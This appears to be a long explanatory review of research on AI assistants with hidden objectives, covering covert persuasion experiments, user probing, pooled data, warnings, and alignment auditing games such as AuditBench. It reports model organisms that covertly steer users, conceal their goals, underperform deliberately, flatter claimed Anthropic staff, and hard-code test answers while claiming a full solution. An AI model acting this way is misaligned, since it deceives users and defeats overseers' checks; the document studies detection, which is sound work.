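Researchers seem to disagree about how dangerous covert persuasion is. Salvi and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can redirect people's choices while remaining nearly invisible, whereas Velez and colleagues doubt that persuasion can easily be both effective and undetected. They measured different things, but standard deviations allow a rough comparison. If people's inclination to report bias follows a bell curve, the increase from 10.7% to 22.3% in the book experiment is a shift of 0.48 standard deviations. The same conversion works for the books people chose.

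| Assistant | Shift in choices or attitudes | Shift in suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive book chatbot | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Subtly persuasive book chatbot | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Covert political chatbot, eight weeks | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Openly persuasive political chatbot, one conversation | 0.36 | 1.55 |

The book figures compare each chatbot with the neutral one, and the political figures for suspicion use the question about trying to persuade.

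On this scale, the two experiments' results agree more than their conclusions do. Both found less influence and less suspicion when the persuasion was covert or subtle. But both persuasive book chatbots shifted choices about twice as much as they raised suspicion, while both political ones raised suspicion about four times as much as they shifted attitudes. These ratios are rough because the questions differed and the smaller effects are uncertain. The rise in suspicion of the subtle book chatbot, for example, could be chance. Still, the ratio of influence to suspicion differs about eightfold between the experiments, which is enough that the task probably matters a great deal.

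One likely reason is that people are quicker to notice an attempt at persuasion in an argument they disagree with than in advice they requested. The book buyers had asked for a recommendation and often had no prior opinion of the books, so a chatbot that argued for one of the books was doing what they wanted. The voters had a position on basic income, and the chatbot argued against it.

Exposure to the hidden agenda also differed. The book conversations were entirely about choosing a book, whereas the covert political chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, the sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics news story to every version of the chatbot to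 create more chances for the policy to come up.

The rarity of persuasive conversations can't fully explain why the effect was so small. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the effect on their attitudes was no larger. Adjusting for people the persuasion never reached raises the estimated effect from 0.034 to 0.068 standard deviations, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

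An earlier test on the same platform supports the idea that a passing remark is a weak form of persuasion, because covert persuasion was more effective when the conversation was about the subject. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which covertly argued for the benefits of social media to some of them and gave the others a balanced view. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later.

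The tenfold difference between the covert and open political chatbots overstates how much concealment weakens persuasion, because the open conversation was also longer and stayed on the subject. The book experiment gives a better estimate, since people did the same task in both conditions. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, while subtle persuasion raised it by 14, so concealment reduced the effect by about 60%. A seller might well accept that reduction, because people reported bias in the subtle chatbot hardly more often than in the neutral one.

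A deployed shopping assistant is more like the book chatbot, because every request for a recommendation gives it a chance to steer the customer. A general chatbot with a political objective would have far fewer chances. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% of those conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

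Neither experiment shows what would happen over months of shopping. Repeated recommendations could reveal a pattern, or they could build trust that makes customers less attentive. The book experiment lasted one session. Velez and colleagues asked about bias and persuasion only at the end of the eight weeks, so their results can't show whether suspicion grew during that time.

### Asking about bias

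Whether researchers ask about bias affects how many people seem to notice it. Salvi and colleagues asked everyone directly, and 11.7% of the search group reported bias. But only 24.4% of the books these people marked were sponsored, close to the 20% expected from guessing, so most had probably noticed something else or nothing in particular. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask, and only one of the 79 people with a neutral adviser voiced a suspicion.

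Suspicions that people volunteer may therefore be rarer but more informative than those they report when asked. In the book experiment, people were about twice as likely to answer "yes" to the question about bias with the persuasive chatbot as with the neutral one. In the advice experiment, 23 of the 154 people whose adviser had a hidden incentive volunteered a suspicion, about twelve times the rate with a neutral adviser. However, only one person with a neutral adviser volunteered a suspicion, and two more would have reduced the ratio to about four.

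The difference matters if hidden objectives are uncommon. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 assistants have a hidden objective. If one user of each assistant were asked about bias, then at the rates from the book experiment, about 11 users would correctly accuse their assistant and 102 would accuse an honest one. If the users weren't asked and the rates from the advice experiment applied, there would be about 7 correct accusations and 12 false ones. An overseer who relied only on unprompted complaints would miss most of the rigged assistants but waste less time on honest ones.

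Participants in these studies may have been more alert than ordinary users. Velez and colleagues told people when they signed up that they might encounter persuasive information, and Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception. But unlike real customers, the book buyers couldn't get a second opinion, because the researchers asked them not to search the web for information about the books and forbade them to use other AI tools.

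## What probing, pooled data and warnings add

Real customers have more options than Salvi and colleagues' book buyers. They can change their behavior and see how the system responds, or compare what they get with what others get. A warning can also give them a reason to check.

### Users who test the algorithm

Many people already behave with the algorithm in mind. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with like, dislike and skip buttons, and analyzed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. They told half the participants that the player would learn their taste and recommend music to them afterward, and the other half that it would learn what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it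 would give more weight to listening time. They gave the rest no such information.

People told about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. The people told about listening time rated about three fewer songs than those told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings, so they weren't just following hints in the instructions. People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped more songs within the first five seconds.

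The player actually chose every song at random, so nothing the participants did affected what they heard. Cen and colleagues did this because a responsive player would have given each person a different sequence of songs, making the groups hard to compare. The experiment therefore shows that people act on their beliefs about an algorithm, but not that they learn anything by doing so. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear similar bands. If the next random song had been punk, the thumbs-up would have seemed to work.

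About 47% of participants described doing similar things on real platforms, such as not "liking" a song they enjoyed so that their feed wouldn't fill up with similar ones. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers, and its results varied a lot between runs.

### What a test can separate

A user who sees many quarrels can stop replying to them. If the quarrels disappear, the feed was probably showing them because the user replied, rather than showing them to everyone.

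But small tests are easy to misread. Suppose a fifth of the videos in a user's feed are about cats. The user likes a cat video, and four of the next ten videos are about cats. Even if the like had no effect, at least four of the next ten would be about cats 12% of the time, so a user who ran this test on eight such topics could expect about one apparent success by chance. Twenty cat videos among the next fifty would be much stronger evidence, since that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. But by then the user has watched and skipped many other videos, any of which could have changed the feed.

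Researchers avoid this problem with scripted test accounts that differ in only one behavior, like those Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. But even a perfect test of this kind mostly reveals which inputs the feed uses, and the same input can serve many objectives. To tell objectives apart, a user has to send signals that feeds with different objectives would treat differently, for example by watching videos on a topic to the end and then pressing "Not Interested". A feed that follows people's stated wishes should show fewer such videos, while one that maximizes viewing time might show more. But the second feed might also show fewer if it treats the button as a sign that the user is about to leave.

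Chatbots are easier to test, because a customer can start a new conversation and change a single detail. A customer who suspects the shop's assistant of favoring the house brand could paste in the specifications of five kettles without their brand names, ask for a ranking, then repeat the request with the names included. If the house kettle rises from fourth place to first, the name made the difference. This could still be innocent, since a brand name is some evidence of reliability. The customer could check by swapping the brand names of the house kettle and an equally reputable rival's kettle.

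Users' strategic behavior can also mislead companies. Cen and colleagues point out that a new algorithm may get more likes in a test because users like its recommendations less and press the button more often to correct them. Users can mislead themselves too, if they hide their interests from a feed and then blame the company's objective for poor recommendations.

### Comparing what different people get

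Pooled data supply the comparison group that a single user lacks. Researchers can collect them through data donation, in which people download their histories from a platform and share them, as TikTok users did for Masood and colleagues. Donated histories show what real people saw, but not what they would have seen if they had behaved differently. Researchers can test this with scripted accounts, although these may not behave like real people.

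Pooled ratings can also reveal an undisclosed change. Masood and colleagues had 68 people browse TikTok in two ten-minute sessions, and secretly hid a small, random share of the recommended videos in one session. Hiding the videos quickly made the experience worse. But such ratings can't show what changed, and they would not have exposed the persuasive book chatbot, whose users were as satisfied as the neutral one's.

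In a crowdsourced comparison, many people look at the same thing at once. Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, describe five such tests of the grocery delivery service Instacart in September 2025. Across the tests, 437 volunteers added the same products from the same store to their carts at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports that 74% of the items had more than one price. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington had five different prices, including $3.99 and $4.69 (Fortune, 2025).

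No shopper could have discovered this alone, because $4.69 is a normal price for eggs. Since everyone shopped at the same store at the same time, the differences couldn't be due to local prices or a sale that had just ended. But the comparison is weaker evidence of why a particular shopper paid more. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and didn't use personal information. Prices based on income could vary as much as random ones, so researchers would have to check whether particular kinds of shoppers got the higher prices. Instacart has since stopped supporting these price tests, and Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the investigation for the change.

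### The Shipt pay records

Shipt, a delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 per order plus 7.5% of the order's value. In 2020 it began moving them to a new formula that it didn't publish. The company said the new formula took account of things like driving distance and shopping time, and would be fairer. Some workers thought they were earning less, but had no way to check the company's claims.

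Organizers first collected screenshots of workers' pay histories and typed the figures into a spreadsheet. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes a tool that automated this. Workers texted their screenshots to a phone number, and software read the value, pay and tip for each order. Workers could then ask how much they would have earned under the old formula. After removing implausible readings and workers with fewer than ten orders, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 people.

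The screenshots didn't show which formula Shipt had used, but the researchers could calculate what the old one would have paid. For an order worth $170.03, this was $5 + 0.075 × $170.03 = $17.75. One worker had received exactly that, so the researchers classified the order as paid under the old formula. Another worker had received $14.00 for an order worth $187.55. The old formula would have paid $19.07, so Shipt must have used the new formula, which paid the worker $5.07 less.

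About 41% of workers earned less under the new formula than they would have under the old one, and half of those lost at least 10%. These losses don't show up in the averages. Orders under the new formula paid $13.58 on average, compared with $12.36 under the old one. Even when the researchers compared each order with what the old formula would have paid for it, the average worker gained $0.57 per order. The losses fell on the same people week after week, so bad luck with a few orders can't explain them.

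This is strong evidence about these 140 workers, because the researchers compared each order with itself, but much weaker evidence about Shipt's workforce of about 200,000. Organizers recruited the participants during a campaign about the change, and people who had lost money may have been more eager to join.

The pay records also don't refute Shipt's claim that the new formula was fairer. A formula that pays more for long drives may well pay less for short ones, so some workers would earn less even if it worked as the company said. To test the claim, the researchers would have needed the distance and shopping time for each order. They detected the change and measured its effect on each worker, but they did not identify the new formula.

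Pooled records can also show whether a formula keeps changing. The October 2020 interim report *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* found that the average payment under the new formula had fallen by about 15% since Shipt extended the formula to all workers. Shipt may have adjusted the formula, or workers may have been getting smaller orders.

### How many choices reveal a shift

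The Shipt analysis worked because the researchers knew what workers would have earned without the change. To test a shopping assistant in a similar way, an analyst needs to know how often customers would choose a sponsored item if nobody steered them. Suppose this is 20%, as it was for random choice in the book experiment. The analyst wants a test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time and has an 80% chance of detecting a real increase. The number of pooled choices needed is roughly

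n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is the 20% and p₁ is the share who choose a sponsored item when the assistant steers them. The factor 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Here are the results for the shares that Salvi and colleagues found with three of their chatbots.

| Chatbot | Chose a sponsored book | Pooled choices needed |
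|---|---|---|
| Neutral, but lists a sponsored book first | 26.8% | About 230 |
| Subtly persuasive | 40.7% | About 27 |
| Persuasive | 61.2% | About 7 |

The formula is only a rough approximation for such small numbers. With seven choices, the analyst could keep false alarms below 5% only by waiting for at least four sponsored books before raising an alarm, and the persuasive chatbot would produce that many only 73% of the time. An exact calculation gives ten choices, with an alarm at five or more sponsored books.

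Only 22.3% of the persuasive chatbot's users reported any bias, but ten users could probably have exposed it by pooling their choices, even if none of the ten had noticed it. Exposing the bias of the subtle chatbot, which few users suspected, would take fewer than thirty.

But the analyst must know which items are sponsored. A house brand is easy to identify because its name is on the box, but a list of book titles doesn't show whether a publisher has secretly paid. An analyst who doesn't know what to look for could test twenty possible patterns, such as a preference for expensive books or for books from a particular publisher. On average, one of the twenty would look suspicious by chance. A test strict enough to prevent this would need about 480 choices instead of 230 to detect the smallest shift in the table.

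The analyst must also know the share of choices that would normally go to sponsored books, which is 20% here. Salvi and colleagues knew it because their software chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real sponsor may promote books that people would have bought anyway. If the analyst has to estimate the normal share from a second group of customers who use an unbiased assistant, detecting the smallest shift requires about 480 choices from each group.

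### Warnings during a conversation

A warning can reach a user who has no data to pool. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat and barks when software detects a manipulative message. In a preregistered experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted 10 of the chatbot's 28 messages to be manipulative. In one, it warmly recommended a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than another nearby. Participants could flag any message they thought was manipulative.

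Each of the following groups had 30 people.

| Help | Manipulative messages flagged | Decisions that followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that people could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

The median flagging rate was 0% in every group, and 80% of participants didn't flag any manipulative messages. The differences in flagging weren't statistically significant, but the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Only the dismissable warnings significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot's steering. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these warnings.

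Oddly, behavior changed a lot but awareness changed little. The dog barked about 13 times at each person in the group with dismissable warnings, yet they later rated the presence of manipulation at 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.51 among people who had received no warnings. They may have seen no point in flagging messages the dog had already barked at, but this doesn't explain their ratings. About four of the 13 barks were at messages the researchers had scripted as neutral. Perhaps people stopped trusting the barks but still took a second look before deciding.

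Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested more detailed warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In their experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective, such as steering someone who wanted help managing money toward risky decisions. After the chatbot's third reply, the interface showed 238 of them which replies were manipulative and what kind of pressure each one used. They could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase and the aim behind it. On a 100-point scale, this group's beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points toward the chatbot's objective, compared with 15.3 points among people without this help.

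An outsider couldn't provide these warnings, because the interface took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply, which included a tactic and an aim. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. When two of them labelled 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs.

The dog's software did better, matching the script on about 80% of messages, probably because its task was easier. The script for favoring one option, for instance, called for two or three warm sentences about it and exactly one plain sentence about the alternative, whereas Smith and colleagues had deliberately made their chatbot subtle. A tool that analyzes only the text may therefore work best against the manipulation that people are most likely to notice themselves.

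A general warning avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on detecting anything. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short notice that developers or others can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. In two preregistered experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots tried to change people's political attitudes, and the warnings reduced the change by about 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take helped no more than the general notice, perhaps because most of them would soon have realized that the chatbot was arguing against their view.

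However, the effect of a notice depends on what it says. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. When people could also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points. The label probably failed because it told people nothing new, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

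### Better detection or more suspicion

These experiments can't show whether the warnings made people better at telling manipulative assistants from honest ones, because none of them included an honest assistant. The dog experiment came closest, since 18 of the chatbot's 28 messages were neutral, but the reported results cover only responses to the manipulative messages. Warned people may have examined the dubious hotel more closely, or they may have become reluctant to follow any suggestion.

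The evidence on whether warnings make people more suspicious of AI in general is mixed. Orchinik and Rand found that their warnings lowered trust in generative AI by only 0.8 points out of 100, which wasn't statistically significant. This makes a broad loss of trust unlikely, but people who trust AI as much as before could still dismiss everything a particular chatbot says, even what is true. Smith and colleagues found that trust in AI assistants fell once people learned what the chatbot was doing, whether or not they had seen the warnings. The belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among people who had seen the warnings.

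The difference between a warning that helps people spot rigged assistants and one that only makes them more suspicious matters most when hidden objectives are rare. In the earlier example with 50 rigged assistants among 1,000, asking users about bias produced about 11 correct accusations and 102 false ones. A warning that only makes people more suspicious might double both numbers, leaving the share of correct accusations at about 10%. If the warning doubled only the correct accusations, that share would rise to about 18%.

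Studies of misinformation give some reason for optimism, because they often test people on both reliable and unreliable material. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which teaching people about manipulative techniques helped them tell the two apart without making them distrust everything. They also cite five studies in which training people to recognize emotional manipulation helped them spot it, but helped them judge what was true only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Most of this research used posts and articles, whereas a chatbot can mix manipulative advice with good advice in the same conversation.

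### What outsiders can obtain

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to inform people that they are dealing with an AI. This kind of notice had no effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A separate EU regulation, which doesn't apply to chatbots, requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how they use any personal data for targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending this idea to chatbots, so that persuasive ones would have to disclose their purpose. They add that these disclosures should be binding and auditable, because operators could otherwise give misleading ones.

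People in the EU can also ask a company for the data it holds about them. Calacci and Pentland reported in 2022 that companies often responded poorly to such requests, but that persistence sometimes worked. In 2021, a court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to share drivers' data and reveal details of their automated decisions. Uber said it might withhold full location records to protect other people's privacy, although drivers could have recorded their own locations. Many people can pool the data they receive from these requests. But each request covers only data about the person who makes it, so a customer can't use one to obtain the instructions a shop has given its assistant.

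Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must give qualified researchers access to publicly available data. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data if they are studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. In principle, they could ask for the posts a feed rejected or the results of A/B tests, which would fill two of the biggest gaps in what users see. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk. A shop with a few hundred thousand customers is too small for these rules, so anyone who suspects its assistant would have to start by comparing what it recommends to different people.

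## How specialist auditors search for a hidden objective

Outsiders can judge a shop's AI assistant only by what it recommends. Specialists at the company that developed the underlying model can also read its training data and examine its internal activity while it writes an answer. In an alignment audit, they systematically investigate whether a seemingly well-behaved model pursues an objective its developers don't want.

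Nobody knows for certain what objectives most models have, so it is hard to tell how often such audits reach the right answer. To find out, researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask auditors who know nothing about that objective to investigate the model.

### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models score highly. They needed to confirm that the model had this objective before grading auditors' answers, so they also tested it on reward-model errors that had not appeared in its training. They showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to text formatted as computer code, even where this makes no sense. When they then asked about a different article, the model sometimes used code formatting in its answer. It picked up such habits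 more often from articles about reward models than from articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians.

The auditors had about a day to look for anything worrying. After that, the researchers would point out one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The auditors would then have two more days to explain the habit and list other behaviors with the same cause. An answer counted as correct if it traced the habit to the errors the model attributed to reward models and named more than 90% of those errors.

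Three teams received the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a sample of its training data. The sample included about 4.5 million general texts, about 70,000 example conversations and 10,000 answers that had scored well in training. About 450 of the general texts, or one in 10,000, discussed the reward models' supposed errors. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies.

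| Team | Access | Hours until the breakthrough | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages and replies only | None after more than 14 | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, each of which responds to particular kinds of text. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the training texts that activate it most.

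### From odd behaviors to one explanation

The auditors easily found odd behaviors but had more trouble working out what they had in common. The model put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, gave the atomic numbers of elements nobody had asked about, and ended answers with film recommendations. Some auditors searched the atomic numbers and similar details for coded messages. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, which turned out to be irrelevant.

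Team 3 started the model's answer with a sentence written as if the model were reminding itself what not to mention, then let the model continue. The auditors sampled hundreds of continuations and looked for recurring themes. Several mentioned reward models, and some referred to an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when two invented names in one training example led it to a document about the study. The names appeared in both because the program that wrote the documents kept reusing them.

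Team 2 started with a catalog of the model's strange replies. It then found a feature that was active whenever the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film, and examined similar features. One of these led to a few training examples that still contained notes the researchers had meant to remove. The team used these examples to find more odd habits. Finally, it gave the model a list of all the habits it had collected and checked which features were most active. The eighth most active concerned errors in reward models.

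Team 1 was a single researcher, who skipped the catalog. The game's instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviors, so the researcher gave the model a sentence describing an AI with such behaviors and looked through the features that activated. The researcher went through almost 200 of them before finding one about errors in reward models.

So all three teams found the same documents. They could then read the list of errors or ask the model about the Oxford study. The list included the chocolate, the films and the atomic numbers, and the documents explained why a model might produce such errors.

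### Why black-box access wasn't enough

Team 4 came close to finding the hidden objective. When it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. But the team never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviors.

Auditors could identify the objective from the model's replies, at least in principle. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, and it learned about the Oxford study from the model's text alone. The model describes the errors when asked about that study, but Team 4 didn't know the study existed.

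It also couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model on each odd habit separately. The training data would have helped, because most of it looked like ordinary conversation and it didn't contain examples of all the habits. So even when no document states the objective, training data can eliminate explanations that the model's replies leave open.

### How much the game proves

Three of the four teams succeeded, but four teams are far too few to estimate a success rate. If three teams each had only a 37% chance of success, all three would still succeed about one time in twenty. The number of teams was also partly an accident. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, which the organizers split on the first day because a member in New York had found the documents before most of the others, in California, were awake. Without the split, the result would have been two out of three.

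The teams differed in size, skill and hours as well as access. Team 4 came from outside Anthropic, while the other teams had colleagues who knew the company's tools. Team 4 worked more than 40 times as long as the researcher on Team 1, so lack of time is a poor explanation for its failure. However, a different group with the same access might have thought of the right question.

A bigger problem is that the training data described the hidden objective. In a real model, an undesired objective may develop from many small influences that no document describes. The game was therefore probably easier than a real audit for the teams that had the data. It may also have been easier for Team 4, since a model trained on text about its objective is more likely to generate text about it.

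An auditor could have finished as quickly as Team 1 without using the autoencoder. Marks and colleagues later tried an ordinary search by meaning, which ranks texts by how closely they match a query. They entered the sentence that Team 1 had given the model, and one of the incriminating documents ranked 20th. This search doesn't use the audited model at all, so Team 1's success is weaker evidence for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, than it first seemed.

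The autoencoder is still useful, because it also worked where the search failed. An auditor who searches the training data for an omelette recipe that contains chocolate finds more recipes. But while the model writes such a recipe, features about errors in reward models are active. The researchers could change what the model wrote by strengthening or suppressing these features, which is better evidence of a cause than a document that happens to mention chocolate.

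Results from an open copy of the model are another reason not to rely on replies alone. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, gave a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, the same objective. Two ways of getting the original model to write as somebody other than the assistant had revealed information about reward models' errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, but in the copy both rates were close to zero. One internal feature responded when the copy cited populations, recommended films or urged people to vote, which suggests that these behaviors have a common cause. But the feature also responds to chemistry and technology, so an auditor might well have passed over it. The researchers didn't run another auditing game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped.

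### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using an automated investigator, a language model that questions another model and then guesses its hidden behavior. It tested the investigator on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, showed up in many conversations, while others appeared only in particular situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy.

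Each behavior appeared in four models. Two had learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, one model was more resistant to disclosing the behavior. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one other tool. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. With 16 runs per model, each figure in the table is based on 896 runs.

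| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a second AI writing the openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a second AI setting up the conversations | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a second AI writing the openings | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
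| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The type of model mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and were less resistant to disclosure, and in 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and were more resistant. The gap was larger with the best tool. With it, the investigator succeeded in about 85% of runs on models that had learned from documents, and the tool's overall average implies about 31% on the others. If real objectives rarely come from documents describing them, the 31% figure is more relevant.

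Similarly, tools that inspect or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 or 4 points on the more resistant models.

The investigator's success also varied widely by behavior. With ordinary chat alone, it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17.

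The scoring is fairly lenient because each run allows ten guesses. With one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat led to a correct guess in one of 16 runs. A developer who didn't know the answer would have had 160 guesses to check.

### Why good tools helped less than expected

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence when tested alone and still fail to improve the investigator's results. One reason is that the investigator often didn't use the tool. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a second AI. When the investigator could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The second AI helped by supplying many varied openings at once.

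Some tools also distracted the investigator. In runs where it read Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the reports. As a result, it got better at spotting deference to users (41 of 64 runs) but worse at spotting concern for animals (37 of 64). The tool for making models more honest was even worse, because the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

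The investigator sometimes had good evidence but still didn't think of the right explanation. One model, given an impossible programming task, wrote code that just returned the answers the tests expected, and presented this as a complete solution. The autoencoder pointed to features about the format of competitive programming problems, so the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's reports described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

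Few people thought of the right rule for the feeds that Popowski and colleagues studied, but those who did could usually apply it. Team 4 had a similar problem, since it is much easier to check whether a model acts to get high scores from reward models than to think of that possibility.

### People and automated auditors

A fair comparison would have people and automated auditors investigate the same set of models with the same access and time. No study appears to have done this. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues (2025) let automated agents investigate the model from the blind auditing game, but one model is a narrow basis for comparison.

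*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) comes closest to settling whether people or automated agents are better at detection. A human team examined ten models to find out which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests. The paper concludes that people are still better than automated agents, whose limitations it calls severe. However, the study had only one human team, which the paper acknowledges is too few to estimate how often people succeed. The result is also a year old. Sheshadri and colleagues, whose own investigator ran on a small model, expect more capable agents to make better use of their tools.

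Two later papers suggest caution about the figures for automated auditors. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditors different resources, such as access to a codebase, and measured how this changed the scores for three behaviors in coding agents, including sycophancy and the use of unintended workarounds. It found that the results can depend on these resources, so a reader needs to know what an automated auditor was given when its audit finds nothing.

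The other paper, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), tested whether 13 of the AuditBench models behaved as documented. To pass, a model had to show its behavior in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed. The paper's method, which adjusts a small number of a model's parameters, worked on all seven. The unmodified model was Qwen3-14B, so the 13 were presumably the smaller versions that Sheshadri and colleagues released alongside the 70B models behind their main results. Still, when a model seldom shows a behavior, missing it is hardly the auditor's fault, so success rates on such models may understate what auditors can do.

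### What auditors have that users lack

Auditors can choose their inputs, including who they claim to be. One of the AuditBench models gave nothing but praise to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An ordinary user could talk to it for years without noticing, and the researchers might think their work deserved the praise. The automated investigator rarely tried different identities in ordinary chat, but when it had the model write the user's messages, many of the imaginary users worked at Anthropic. It then tried claiming different employers and identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models.

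Specialist auditors can also repeat a test until something rare turns up. In the blind auditing game, asking the model to write both sides of a conversation revealed the errors of reward models in 11 of 900 attempts. At that rate, an auditor needs about 190 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it once. A program can make that many in a few minutes, but most customers wouldn't try so many times. Auditors still have to notice the result, and Team 3 missed it when they let the model write without any prompt. A few of the long texts it produced briefly mentioned the errors, but the team overlooked them.

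Training data was the most valuable access in the game, since every team that had it succeeded. It is unclear how much it would help with a real objective, because there may be no document to find. Access to internals has a more mixed record. Team 1 used it to find an answer quickly, but a search could have found the same answer, and it helped AuditBench's investigator mainly with the easiest models. So far, it may be most useful for testing an explanation the auditor already has, by changing a feature and seeing whether the behavior changes.

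Auditors' simplest advantage is that they have a reason to suspect something. About 78% of the people who used Salvi and colleagues' persuasive book chatbot reported no bias, and most of them presumably never asked themselves whether there was any. Auditors start with that question, though in these games they had a better reason to suspect something than they would have in practice. Every model in the blind auditing game and AuditBench had something to find, so neither can show how often auditors would accuse an honest model. The coded messages that some teams looked for and the false admissions that misled the investigator suggest that auditors would make such accusations.

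A real auditor also has to decide when to stop. Team 4 knew there was a hidden cause and still hadn't found it after 70 hours. In a real audit, without that knowledge, the team might have stopped and reported only some harmless quirks.

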